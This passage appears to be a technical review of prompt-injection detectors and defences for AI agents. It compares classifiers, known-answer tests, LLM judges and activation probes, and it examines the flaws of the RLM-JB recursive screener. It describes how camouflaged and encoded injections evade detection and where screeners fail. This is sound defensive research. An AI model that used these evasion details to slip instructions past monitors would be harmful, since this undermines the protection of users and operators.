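Sending uncertain verdicts to a human would have caught very few of these misses. Llama reported high confidence in 118 of its 122 wrong "clean" verdicts, and Gemini in 58 of 60. Llama was just as confident about the 14 camouflaged payloads it caught, so its confidence didn't indicate whether it was right. (Llama's 122 misses and 14 catches add up to 136 for 135 trials, a discrepancy too small to affect the result.) Pai suggests that the payloads Llama caught had kept a trace of commanding language, which its examples had taught it to look for.

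Llama Guard 3 missed every camouflaged payload for a different reason. It sorts text into 13 categories of harm, such as violence and hate speech, and advice to sell a stock fits none of them. It also flagged few of the obvious payloads, so its zero detection rate is mostly evidence that it is unsuited to this task. As Pai notes in a later paper, *PARSE* (2026), this part of the test also used stand-in payloads because the original camouflaged texts were not saved. The originals might have given a slightly different figure, but they would also have lacked harmful content.

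As the agent, Llama followed 11.8% of the camouflaged payloads and 18.9% of the obvious ones. Gemini followed 65.9% of the camouflaged payloads and 55.4% of the obvious ones. Both models are old and far weaker than current ones, so the detection rates probably overstate the problem for an operator who uses a frontier model as the detector. The attacks also tried to make the agent reach a wrong conclusion, not make a tool call. OpenAI's email is evidence that similar wording can lead an agent to send data out, but it is a single case.

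*Confidently Wrong* provides independent evidence that detectors rely heavily on harmful subject matter. Its three classifiers missed 69%, 69% and 97% of instructions that sounded harmless but changed the agent's task, such as an order to answer in another language. A small language model used as a detector missed 80.5%. The instructions were not written to blend in with the documents that contained them, so a harmless subject alone was often enough to avoid detection.

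In a further experiment, a classifier from the security company ProtectAI gave harmless-sounding instructions an average attack score of 0.600 when they were placed in 600 characters of neutral padding, but 0.007 when they were placed in a coherent document of the same length. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero regardless of the surrounding text.

Camouflaged instructions can therefore evade detectors even in short documents. Pai's documents were about a page long, so the detectors could fail in the same way if a long email thread were cut into page-length pieces. Much smaller pieces might help some detectors. ProtectAI's classifier gave harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 gave them only 0.001 on their own, so isolating these instructions would not help that detector.

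### What helps against camouflage

Adjusting the detection threshold did not fix the classifiers in *Confidently Wrong*. Even with thresholds set on the harmless documents themselves to allow 1% false positives, they missed 96% to 100% of the harmless-sounding instructions. The language model used as a detector usually gave attacks higher scores than harmless documents (0.909, where 0.5 is guessing), so a threshold suited to documents could help it catch some of the attacks it missed.

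Another simple remedy is to show the detector examples of camouflage. Pai added one camouflaged example from each field to the detector's prompt, which raised Gemini's detection rate from 54.8% to 90.4% but Llama's only from 11.1% to 19.4%. Gemini could apparently recognise most camouflage once given examples, which is encouraging for stronger models. The test was fairly easy, though, because the examples came from the same three fields as the test documents. The study's metrics also leave out false positives, and a detector that treats expert recommendations as suspicious may flag many genuine ones.

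Other defences change what the agent reads, so they don't depend on finding the instruction. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, compared several on the same 45 tasks. Spotlighting puts markers around the document to show that it is untrusted. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the document. Paraphrasing has a language model rewrite the document in neutral language before the agent sees it. The table shows how often camouflaged attacks succeeded:

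| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

Paraphrasing was the only one of these defences that clearly helped all three models. According to Pai, it works by removing the authoritative phrasing that camouflage relies on. Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest of the three, followed none of the obvious injections even without a defence, but it followed 14.4% of the camouflaged ones. A model's resistance to obvious attacks is therefore poor evidence that it will resist camouflaged ones.

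The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. On the same tasks, camouflaged attacks succeeded against undefended Gemini 21.1% of the time in this study and 65.9% in the earlier one. The two studies used different payloads, and differences in judging may also have contributed to the gap.

The documents in both studies were also synthetic. For *PARSE*, Pai built 122 tasks on real ones, including company filings, US federal regulations and medical abstracts, each cut to at most 500 words. Language models still wrote the tasks and payloads. The paper also introduces a defence, likewise called PARSE, which tries to weaken suspicious sentences without losing the facts around them:

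1. A model identifies the document's field and scores how strongly the whole document recommends or instructs. Documents that score below 0.5 get a simple paraphrase and skip the remaining steps.
2. For the other documents, a model labels each sentence as factual, directive or mixed, scores how likely it is to be an injection, and lists the document's facts.
3. A stronger model rewrites the document. It neutralises the most suspicious sentences, lightly edits the doubtful ones and leaves the rest alone.
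4. A final check looks for every listed fact in the new version. If any are missing, PARSE repeats the rewriting once.

The name stands for "provenance-aware retrieval sanitization", but PARSE doesn't know who wrote each sentence. It judges sentences by their content and keeps a record of the scores and labels. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
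|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Sandwiching | 18.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

Paraphrasing lost nearly all its benefit on real documents and made the agent less useful. In one company filing, it replaced exact sales figures with a remark about substantial growth, so the agent could no longer calculate anything from them. PARSE had the lowest attack success rate, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of defences tested. Out of 122 attacks, four fewer succeeded against PARSE than against spotlighting, which is much simpler and let the agent complete more tasks.

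It is also unclear which part of PARSE helps. PARSE sent 59% of the documents to the simple paraphrase, which had no measurable benefit on its own. Pai did not keep the outcome of each trial, so nobody can check whether the gain came from the documents that went through every step. In the surviving records, payload sentences had a mean suspicion score of 0.406, compared with 0.019 for legitimate sentences, but only 42.2% of payload sentences scored high enough for the strongest rewriting.

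If PARSE misclassifies an injected instruction as a fact, its final check, which is meant to preserve facts, will make sure the instruction reaches the agent. Pai identified this risk but did not test how easily an attacker could exploit it.

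## What can a detector do in a single pass?

Most detectors that read the input once follow one of four designs. They differ in what they read, what they compute and what they return:

| Design | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (Protect AI's model, Prompt Guard, PIGuard) | The text alone | A probability, learned from labelled examples | A score, which a threshold turns into a verdict |
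| Known-answer test (DataSentinel) | The text, after an instruction to repeat a secret key | Whether a model still repeats the key | "Contaminated" or "clean" |
| General language model as judge (PromptArmor) | The text and a question about it, with the user's task if the operator includes it | A written answer | A verdict and the suspicious passage |
| Reading of internal states | A model's activations or attention weights as it works on the text | A score from a small trained classifier | A score for the whole input, or for each token |

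### Small classifiers

Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are all versions of DeBERTa, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Their developers trained them on texts labelled as injections or harmless. Given a new email, each detector returns the probability that the email is an injection, and the operator blocks any that score above a chosen threshold. This takes much less compute than running a large model.

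Training can teach a classifier to react to single words. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) showed that Protect AI's classifier flagged a harmless question about ignoring a warning in some code, and that its attention was concentrated on the word "ignore". Li and Liu then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one to three words common in injections. The open-source classifiers they tested wrongly flagged more than 40% of them.

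To remedy this, they trained their own classifier, now called PIGuard, and then ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens and added these to the training data. The resulting classifier averaged more than 83% accuracy across harmless texts, attacks, and harmless texts with trigger words.

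A classifier's error rates also vary a lot from one test to another. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on 5,000 clean and 5,000 injected texts. Prompt Guard flagged 69.9% of the clean texts and missed 1.2% of the injections, while Protect AI's classifier flagged 2.5% of the clean texts and missed 46.5% of the injections. An operator therefore needs to measure both rates on the kind of text the agent will read.

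### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test uses a model's own weakness to detect an attack. Before the supplier's email, the detector places an instruction to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the email is harmless, the model should return the key. If it contains an injected instruction, the model may follow that instead and leave out the key. The detector flags the email x when

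k ∉ g(s + x)

where k is the key, s is the instruction containing it, and g(s + x) is the model's output. The attacker can't simply tell the model to print the key, because he doesn't know it.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this the most effective detection method then available, though it missed attacks that didn't override the detector's instruction. The method's accuracy depends heavily on the model used. In Zhong and colleagues' test, Llama 3 8B missed 99.5% of injections because it nearly always returned the key, while Falcon-7B lost the key on 81.8% of clean texts. A good detection model is easily distracted by injections but not by ordinary text.

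Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trained a model to behave this way by alternating between two steps:

1. They search for wording that makes the agent's model carry out an injected task while the detection model still returns the key.
2. They adjust the detection model so that it loses the key on those texts but keeps it on clean ones.

In the DataSentinel paper's own tests, the detector had a false positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of injections. Those tests drew both the user's task and the attacker's from seven language tasks, such as summarising text and detecting spam. Injections aimed at agents ask for tool calls instead, which may be one reason DataSentinel did much worse on AgentDojo. The method is also less effective when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) identifies a structural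 vulnerability in known-answer detection that further training can't easily fix.

### Asking a language model to judge

PromptArmor uses a language model with no special training to clean tool results before the agent sees them. It prompts this guardrail model once to say whether the supplier thread contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected text. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so PromptArmor searches for the copied words in order, allowing any characters between them. It then deletes the matching passage so that the agent can continue the user's task.

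This fuzzy matching handles small copying errors, but it would fail if the model paraphrased the passage. If the model copied only part of the instruction, the rest would reach the agent.

In July 2025, Shi and colleagues compared PromptArmor with other detectors on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as the agent. The last two columns show the share of user tasks completed under attack and the share of attacker goals reached:

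| Defence | False positive rate | Injections missed | User tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| Protect AI's DeBERTa model | 28.4% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 38.6% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the guardrail in the last row. As an undefended agent, it carried out more than half of the attacker's goals, but when asked directly whether the same text contained an injection, it almost never missed one. The agent also completed more of the user's tasks with the injected passage removed than it did with no defence. With the DeBERTa classifier it completed fewer, probably because the classifier flagged over a quarter of the clean tool results.

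The guardrail model has to be capable enough. With Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, PromptArmor flagged 62.6% of clean tool results. When the model reasoned before answering, it instead missed 75.7% of injections. Qwen3-8B missed 26.6% without reasoning and 15.8% with it, and Qwen3-32B made almost no errors either way. The wording of the prompt also mattered, at least for a weak model. GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% of injections until Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection.

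The near-perfect result covers a narrow range of attacks. The main comparison used four fixed templates: an order to ignore earlier instructions, a fake system message, a message presented as important, and a version of that message that included the user's name and the agent's model. All four begin with conspicuous wording that a judge can learn to expect, while a camouflaged instruction has no such opening. The models are also dated, and a current one would probably do at least as well on these templates.

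### What later tests found

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, tested the same kinds of detectors on 13 datasets, including question answering, summarisation and code completion. The injected tasks were more realistic than in many earlier benchmarks. They included phishing links, advertisements and false notices that a service had failed, each written to suit the document. The researchers inserted each task either on its own or wrapped in a combination of familiar injection tricks. These are the averages, with the score on the user's tasks measured when there was no attack:

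| Detector | Score on user tasks | Attack success, with tricks | Attack success, task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 50% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 26% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 25% | 30% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 27% |
| AttentionTracker | 15% | 0% | 0% |

PromptArmor did not interfere with the user's tasks, but it stopped few attacks. Geng, Yin and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, and PromptArmor depends so heavily on its guardrail model that a weaker model could explain much of the gap. Few attacks succeeded against DataSentinel and AttentionTracker, again partly because of false alarms.

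On AgentDojo itself, with GPT-4o as the agent, PromptArmor reduced attack success from 42% to 6%. But it lowered the share of user tasks completed from 52% to 38%, whereas Shi and colleagues had measured an increase. The later study therefore confirms that a language model can catch AgentDojo's standard attacks, but not that it can do so without causing the agent to complete fewer user tasks.

### Reading the model's internal states

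The fourth design uses a model's internal activations as it reads the text. Dong and colleagues published classifiers of this kind in August 2026. The classifiers draw on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, which the researchers ran on AgentDojo tasks with 92 combinations of system prompt, task environment and attack. They recorded each model's activations at the last position before the first word of each response. They counted an injection as a positive case whether or not the agent obeyed it.

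Their detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A standard function converts z into a probability. Dong and colleagues trained the probes on eight combinations of environment, attack and system prompt, and tested them on 16 others in which all three were new. The scores of 0.934 to 0.979 mentioned earlier come from this test, so the probes had learned more than the details of their training cases. For Qwen3-8B, 256 training examples were enough to reach 0.909.

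These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the layer of each model that did best on the test set. The scores measure how well a probe ranks injected cases above clean ones, not how many false alarms an operator would get at a given threshold.

To turn detection into a defence, Dong and colleagues insert a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score exceeds 0.5. The warning remains in use for the next three turns. They tested this on the hardest attack settings for six models, three of which appear here:

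| Model | Attack success, no defence | Reminder after every tool result | Warning triggered by probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For Qwen3.5-27B, a plain reminder after every tool result worked almost as well as the probe. The probe mainly helped by making the stronger warning less disruptive. When Qwen3-8B received that warning on every turn, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time, but the model completed only 54.3% of clean tasks. When the probe triggered the warning instead, the model completed 69.1% of them.

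Zhong and colleagues' detector, Rennervate, uses attention instead of activations and can locate an injection as well as detect it. It measures how strongly the first 32 tokens of the model's answer attend to each token of the input. A small network then labels every input token as injected or clean, and Rennervate flags the text if it finds more than five injected tokens in a row. It can also delete the injected tokens, as PromptArmor does. Its accuracy was 97.9% to 99.6% across five models, all now old. The injected tasks were trivial questions, such as naming the first month of the year. On new kinds of task, accuracy fell to 80.2% in one case.

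Both methods need access to a model's internals. Companies that run open models on their own hardware have this access, and so do the developers of closed models, but customers who use closed models over the internet don't. Dong and colleagues found a possible workaround. When Qwen3-8B reread records of other models' work, a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as each model's own probe. An operator could run a small open model beside a closed agent to read what the agent reads. The records came from open models, so the idea still needs testing on closed ones.

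### Why the detector needs the user's task

Suppose a message in the supplier thread says "forward the invoices to this address". If the user asked the assistant to summarise the thread and file the invoices, that instruction is an injection. If the user asked it to do what the supplier requests in that message, forwarding the invoices is correct. A detector that sees only the message must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

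Many benchmarks don't expose this problem because their documents rarely contain legitimate instructions, so a detector can score well by flagging every instruction it finds. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, ran these tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. With no attack and no detector, it completed 28 of the 60. It completed 12 with PIGuard and none with Protect AI's classifier. When Geng, Yin and colleagues ran PromptArmor on AgentDyn, it reduced attack success from 40% to 1%, but also reduced task completion from 56% to 6%.

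Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik built a detector that takes the user's task into account. It scores each sentence of a tool result using an encoder φ, a model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The score depends on two such lists:

φ(sentence) and φ(task + full text) − φ(task + text without the sentence)

The detector builds two representations of each sentence, one of what it means alone and one of how much it changes the meaning of everything else, including the user's request. A small network turns the two into a probability, and the detector deletes any sentence whose probability is above 0.5.

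| Detector on AgentDyn | Clean tasks completed, of 60 | Attack success, standard attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 50.0% |
| Full version | 22 | 3.5% |
| Without the user's task | 17 | 7.9% |
| Without the surrounding text | 10 | 2.8% |

This is some evidence that both the task and the surrounding text help, but the evidence for the task is weak. Leaving out the task reduced the number of completed tasks by five, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced it by eight. A higher threshold deletes fewer sentences and should, if anything, increase the number of completed tasks, so much of the variation may be chance. On AgentDojo, leaving out the task made little difference, as expected, since few documents there contain helpful instructions.

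A language model used as a judge can take the task into account more directly, since the operator can include it in the prompt. The operator then has to specify which instructions the task authorises, which is harder than it looks. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its judge the user's task, the untrusted text, the agent's response and a list of rules. Under one rule, an instruction is not an injection if the action it leads to is necessary for the task. Under another, if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, any instructions in it count as harmless. The second rule prevents many false alarms, but it would also clear the invoice message, because the user asked the assistant to read the supplier's thread.

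Knowing the task also doesn't help a detector when the attacker's text gives a false answer to the user's question. If the user asks which account the supplier wants paid, the attacker only needs to name the wrong one. In question-answering tests by Geng, Yin and colleagues, planted falsehoods of this kind succeeded 81% of the time with no defence, 82% with PromptArmor and 44% with DataSentinel. AttentionTracker reduced the rate to 1%, but it also stopped the system from answering any questions, even when there was no attack.

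## How does recursive screening work?

Recursive screening comes from the recursive language model (RLM), a general method for working with long texts. Shavit adapted the method for security in a detector called RLM-JB, which keeps less of the original than readers might expect from the name.

### The recursive language model

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, argue that a model should not read a very long text directly. In their method, software stores the text as a variable in a programming session, and a root model writes code to examine it. The code can print a passage, search for a word, cut the text into pieces, or send a piece to a worker model with a question. The algorithm has seven steps:

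1. Start a programming session and store the text, P, in it as a variable.
2. Add a function to the session that sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer.
3. Start a history that contains only a few facts about P, such as its length, its opening words and how to access parts of it.
4. Give the history to the root model, which writes some code.
5. Run the code, which may change variables in the session and print output.
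6. Add the code to the history, along with a few facts about the output, such as its length and opening words.
7. If the code has set a variable called Final, return its value as the answer. Otherwise go back to step 4.

Suppose P is the supplier thread and the question is whether any message contains an instruction aimed at an AI assistant. In the first round, the root model might print the start of the thread and see that every message begins with a sender's name. In the second, it could write a loop that splits the thread at those names, sends each message to a worker model and saves the answers in a list, so the root model would read very little of the thread. In the third, it could ask a model to draw a conclusion from the list and store that conclusion in Final.

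Many other agents can run code and delegate work, but Zhang and colleagues point to three ways an RLM differs. Its root model starts with a few facts about the text instead of having the whole text in its context window. An RLM can also assemble its answer in a variable, so the answer can be longer than one an ordinary agent writes word by word. The most important difference is that an RLM can call other models from inside a loop. A few lines of code can put the same question to 10,000 passages, whereas an ordinary agent would have to write out 10,000 requests.

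Step 6 keeps the history short. If the root model's window holds K tokens and each round adds at most c tokens, the model can take about K/c rounds. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per round, that is about 136 rounds, each of which can start any number of calls.

The recursion depth determines which models the code can call. At depth 0, it can't call any. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models. At greater depths, it can call further RLMs, which have their own programming sessions and can split their piece of the text again.

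### What recursion adds

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on several long-text benchmarks, including OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. In OOLONG, the model gets a long list of short questions and is asked about their categories, for instance whether one category is more common than another. The list doesn't state the categories, so the model has to classify nearly every line. In OOLONG-Pairs, the answers depend on nearly every pair of lines, and 1,000 lines make 499,500 pairs. The OOLONG texts were 131,000 tokens long and the OOLONG-Pairs texts 32,000, so both fitted in GPT-5's context window.

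| Method | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text directly | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| RLM, depth 0 (code only) | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

In the experiments, GPT-5 was the root model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered its calls. On OOLONG-Pairs, code alone, without calls to other models, accounted for most of the gain at depth 1. But on OOLONG, GPT-5 did worse with code alone than by reading the text. A root model that can't call other models tends to sort lines by keyword, which is a poor substitute for sorting them by meaning.

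Qwen3-Coder, an open model, did much worse on OOLONG at depths 2 and 3 than at depth 1. It often writes code with syntax errors, and each further level requires it to write more code. The benchmarks are also small, with 50 OOLONG tasks and 20 OOLONG-Pairs queries, so differences of a few points mean little.

Later studies found smaller benefits from model calls. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) retested the same two models in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*. On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored 53.0 with model calls and 50.5 without them, a gap of 2.5 points compared with the 20 points Zhang and colleagues had found. GPT-5 did better without calls on questions about code repositories (65.2 against 59.5) and on research questions over 1,000 documents (89.7 against 86.0). Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that most of an RLM's benefit comes from handling the text through code.

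RLMs also often did worse than the model alone on texts under 131,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words. Nearly all email threads are shorter than that. Recursion helped most with structured material such as code, and less with long dialogues and documents, which are more like email threads.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two other open models on 20 samples per condition. With depth-1 recursion, Kimi K2's OOLONG score fell from 86.6 to 60.0, while DeepSeek v3.2's rose from 0 to 42.1. DeepSeek scored zero without recursion because it found the answers but didn't put them in the required format, so some of its gain may come from better formatting. On a simpler test, finding one planted phrase in a long text, both models found every phrase without recursion. At depth 1, DeepSeek found 85% and Kimi 90%.

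Each of these benchmarks resembles part of detection, though none tests it directly. An injected instruction usually sits in one place, like the planted phrase, but the detector doesn't know its wording and so has to understand every line, as in OOLONG. A split payload is more like OOLONG-Pairs, because the detector has to compare passages. Recursion helped GPT-5 most on OOLONG-Pairs, so a detector built on an RLM might do well against split payloads, but RLM-JB leaves out the step that would make this possible.

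### Two descriptions of RLM-JB

Shavit describes RLM-JB in the paper's main text and again in a mathematical appendix, and the two descriptions don't match. In the main text, the chunks overlap and the root model pieces together attacks spread over several of them, whereas in the appendix the chunks adjoin without overlapping and no step compares them. The appendix ends with a table contrasting a "strategy-based" version, in which the root model picks the settings, with a "true RLM" version, in which it doesn't.

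The paper doesn't say which version produced its scores. The appendix is more precise, so the stages below follow its formulas. Silverfort has released the code, so an operator can check what the software does before relying on it.

In an invented example, a supplier thread has 12,000 characters in 40 paragraphs. One 300-character paragraph, 2.5% of the text, contains a request for the reader to send the invoices to an outside address.

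### Decoding the input

RLM-JB starts by checking whether the input x looks like Base64. It does if

length(x) ≥ N and b64(x) ≥ δ

where b64(x) is the share of characters that belong to the Base64 alphabet, and N and δ are thresholds that the appendix leaves unspecified. If x also decodes without an error, the decoded text x′ replaces it. Otherwise x′ is the same as x. The supplier thread is plain English and passes through unchanged.

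This test covers the whole input at once, so it misses an encoded passage inside ordinary text. The Base64 alphabet includes every English letter, so roughly 80% of the characters in normal prose already qualify. If the outsider encoded his paragraph, it would grow to 400 characters, but the share of qualifying characters in the whole thread would rise by less than one percentage point. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because software can't decode an entire email thread as Base64.

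The main text describes a better design, which looks for encoded spans and passes on both the original and the decoded version. The repair is to search for long unbroken runs of Base64 characters, decode each run separately, and screen both versions. Keeping the original matters because a harmless string may happen to decode into something, and if only the decoded version were passed on, the worker model would never see the real text.

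*RLM-JB*, Silverfort's own account of the detector, reports tests on Base64 strings damaged so that a standard decoder fails. Under the appendix's rules, such a string would reach the worker models undecoded. To catch it, a worker would have to read the damaged Base64 or flag the string itself as suspicious.

### Cutting the text

The next stage divides x′ into chunks by fixed rules:

- If x′ has fewer than 200 characters, it stays whole.
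- If it contains at least two paragraphs separated by blank lines, each paragraph becomes a chunk, except those below a minimum length.
- Otherwise, the detector cuts it into blocks of 1,200 characters.

Suppose 12 of the thread's 40 paragraphs are greetings and sign-offs below the minimum length. That leaves 28 chunks, one of which is the malicious paragraph. The instruction made up 2.5% of the thread but makes up all of its chunk, so the worker model reads it without any surrounding text to dilute it.

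This is close to the ideal case, and small changes to the thread would spoil it. The detector discards short paragraphs, so an instruction that fits on one line might never reach a worker. The appendix's claim that the chunks together make up the whole text is also true only if the detector discards nothing. The detector should instead attach each short paragraph to its neighbour.

Long paragraphs cause the opposite problem. The 1,200-character limit applies only when the text has no usable paragraph breaks, so a pasted log of 30,000 characters becomes a single chunk if the text contains another paragraph. An instruction inside the log would be about as diluted as in a single-pass detector. Splitting any chunk over 1,200 characters again would fix this.

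The fixed blocks also don't overlap, although the main text describes them as overlapping. A boundary would therefore split a 300-character instruction in about a quarter of its possible starting positions. If neighbouring blocks shared 300 characters, every passage of up to 300 characters would appear whole in at least one block. Each new block would then cover only 900 new characters, so a long text would need about a third more blocks.

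### Asking the worker models

For each chunk, the detector prepares a record containing the chunk, its number and the total number of chunks. The appendix gives two ways to process this record. In the first, the root model reads the opening of the text and writes code that the detector reuses for every chunk, so whoever wrote the opening could influence that code. In the second, a separate RLM runs on each chunk and writes the code that calls the worker model.

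Either way, the worker that reads the malicious paragraph learns that it is, say, chunk 17 of 28. It doesn't learn what the other chunks contain or what the user asked the assistant to do. Its verdict has four parts:

v = (y, γ, A, e)

Here y is the label, malicious or safe, γ is a confidence from 0 to 100, A is a set of attack types, and e is a short explanation. For the invoice paragraph, a worker might return "malicious", 80, "data theft" and a note that the text contains a request to send invoices to an outside address. Or it might return "safe", because suppliers do make such requests.

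The workers can run in parallel because no chunk depends on another. If k chunks go to w workers and one call takes time T, the stage takes roughly k × T / min(w, k). With seven workers, the 28 chunks take about as long as four calls in a row.

The detector then gets a verdict from each reply by trying to read it as JSON, a common data format, and then as a Python dictionary. If both attempts fail, it records the chunk as safe, with zero confidence and the explanation "Segment classified as SAFE." It also replaces any wording about a parsing failure in the explanations. Someone checking the log may therefore be unable to tell a failed check from a successful one.

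Unreadable replies are common enough in RLMs to matter. In Wang's tests, Kimi K2 sometimes returned Python code instead of an answer. Its reasoning tags also broke the parser in every RLM run until Wang changed the software. Zhang and colleagues found that 16% of the turns they collected from Qwen3-Coder misused the marker for a final answer. Both models were running whole analyses, which is harder than returning one verdict, so a worker should fail less often.

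The failures may not be random, though. A model trained to avoid harmful content might refuse to discuss a chunk that contains some, and RLM-JB would count the refusal as a safe verdict. If 5% of a worker's replies to malicious chunks were unreadable, a recall of 98% would fall to about 93%.

The appendix already lists "error" among the detector's possible outputs, so the fix is simple. The parser could return "error" when a worker's reply is unreadable, then try the worker again. If the second reply is also unreadable, the detector should hold the input for review.

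### From chunk verdicts to a final verdict

To combine the results, RLM-JB counts the chunks labelled malicious:

m = number of chunks with y = malicious

If any chunk is malicious (m > 0), the screener labels the whole input malicious. The final confidence is the highest among the malicious chunks, and the final list of attack types combines the lists from those chunks. The supplier thread has one malicious chunk, so the verdict is "malicious" with that chunk's confidence of 80.

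The workers' confidence does not affect the label. One malicious verdict marks the whole thread as malicious, whether its confidence is 5 or 95. This favours recall, but a false alarm on any one chunk is enough to block a harmless thread.

The detector then applies several rules to the full text, which can change the verdict:

| What the rule looks for | Change of verdict | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
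| Signs of indirect weapon instructions | Safe to malicious | At least 85 |
| Signs of a "reporting context", with no weapon signs | Malicious to safe | At most 30 |
| Base64 input with jailbreak keywords in the decoded data | Safe to malicious | At least 85 |
| Base64 input that decodes to barely readable text | Safe to malicious | At least 75 |

The appendix doesn't define the weapon signs or the reporting context. The second rule is presumably meant to stop the detector from blocking news articles and security reports that describe attacks. But the rule checks the whole text, not just the chunk that caused the alarm. If someone had pasted a news article into the supplier thread, the rule could change the verdict from "malicious" to "safe", reduce the confidence from 80 to 30 and empty the list of attack types.

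Shavit guarantees that one correctly flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole input, but notes that this holds only before these rules are applied. A safer version would apply the reporting rule only to the flagged chunk, and only if that chunk was flagged for its subject matter, because an instruction to send invoices abroad is just as dangerous when it appears beside a news report.

The chunk verdicts show which paragraph caused the alarm, so an operator could remove only that paragraph, much as PromptArmor does, instead of blocking the whole thread.

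### How much of the recursion is left

In the original RLM, the root model makes nearly all the decisions about how to analyse a text. In the version of RLM-JB in the appendix, it makes almost none:

| Decision | Original RLM | RLM-JB |
|---|---|---|
| How to cut the text | Root model | Fixed rules |
| Which pieces to check | Root model | All chunks that remain after cutting |
| How to call the worker | Root model's code | Root model's code |
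| Whether to look at a piece again | Root model | No second look |
| How to combine the answers | Root model | One malicious chunk is enough, subject to the override rules |
| When to stop | Root model | After the last chunk |

In the strategy-based version, the root model could choose how to decode and split the text, which threats to focus on, and whether to combine the verdicts by majority, by threshold or by the strict rule. In the later version, it only writes code that sends a chunk to a worker and reads the reply. A programmer could write that code once and reuse it for every input.

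Shavit excluded some models, including Llama-4-Maverick, because the pipeline needs a model that supports code execution. With fixed code, any model that can classify a paragraph could act as the worker. Fixed code would also keep the beginning of an untrusted text from influencing how the detector works.

A fixed procedure is not necessarily worse than free recursion. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, replaced the root model's code with a small set of tested operations: split a text, apply a function to every piece, filter the pieces, combine the results and form pairs. Their system, λ-RLM, works on a text P as follows:

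f(P) = M(P) if P is no longer than τ

f(P) = combine(f(P₁), …, f(Pₖ)) otherwise

M is the language model, τ is the maximum length of a piece it should read, and P₁ to Pₖ are the pieces of P. Any piece longer than τ is cut again. This is recursion, even though no model controls how it is done. Cutting long pieces again would prevent the 30,000-character chunk in RLM-JB.

The number of model calls is also known in advance. For a text of length n, it is kᵈ + 1, where d is log base k of n/τ, rounded up. With a limit τ of 1,200 characters and k = 2, the supplier thread would need four rounds of halving. This gives 16 pieces of 750 characters and 17 calls, including one to identify the type of task.

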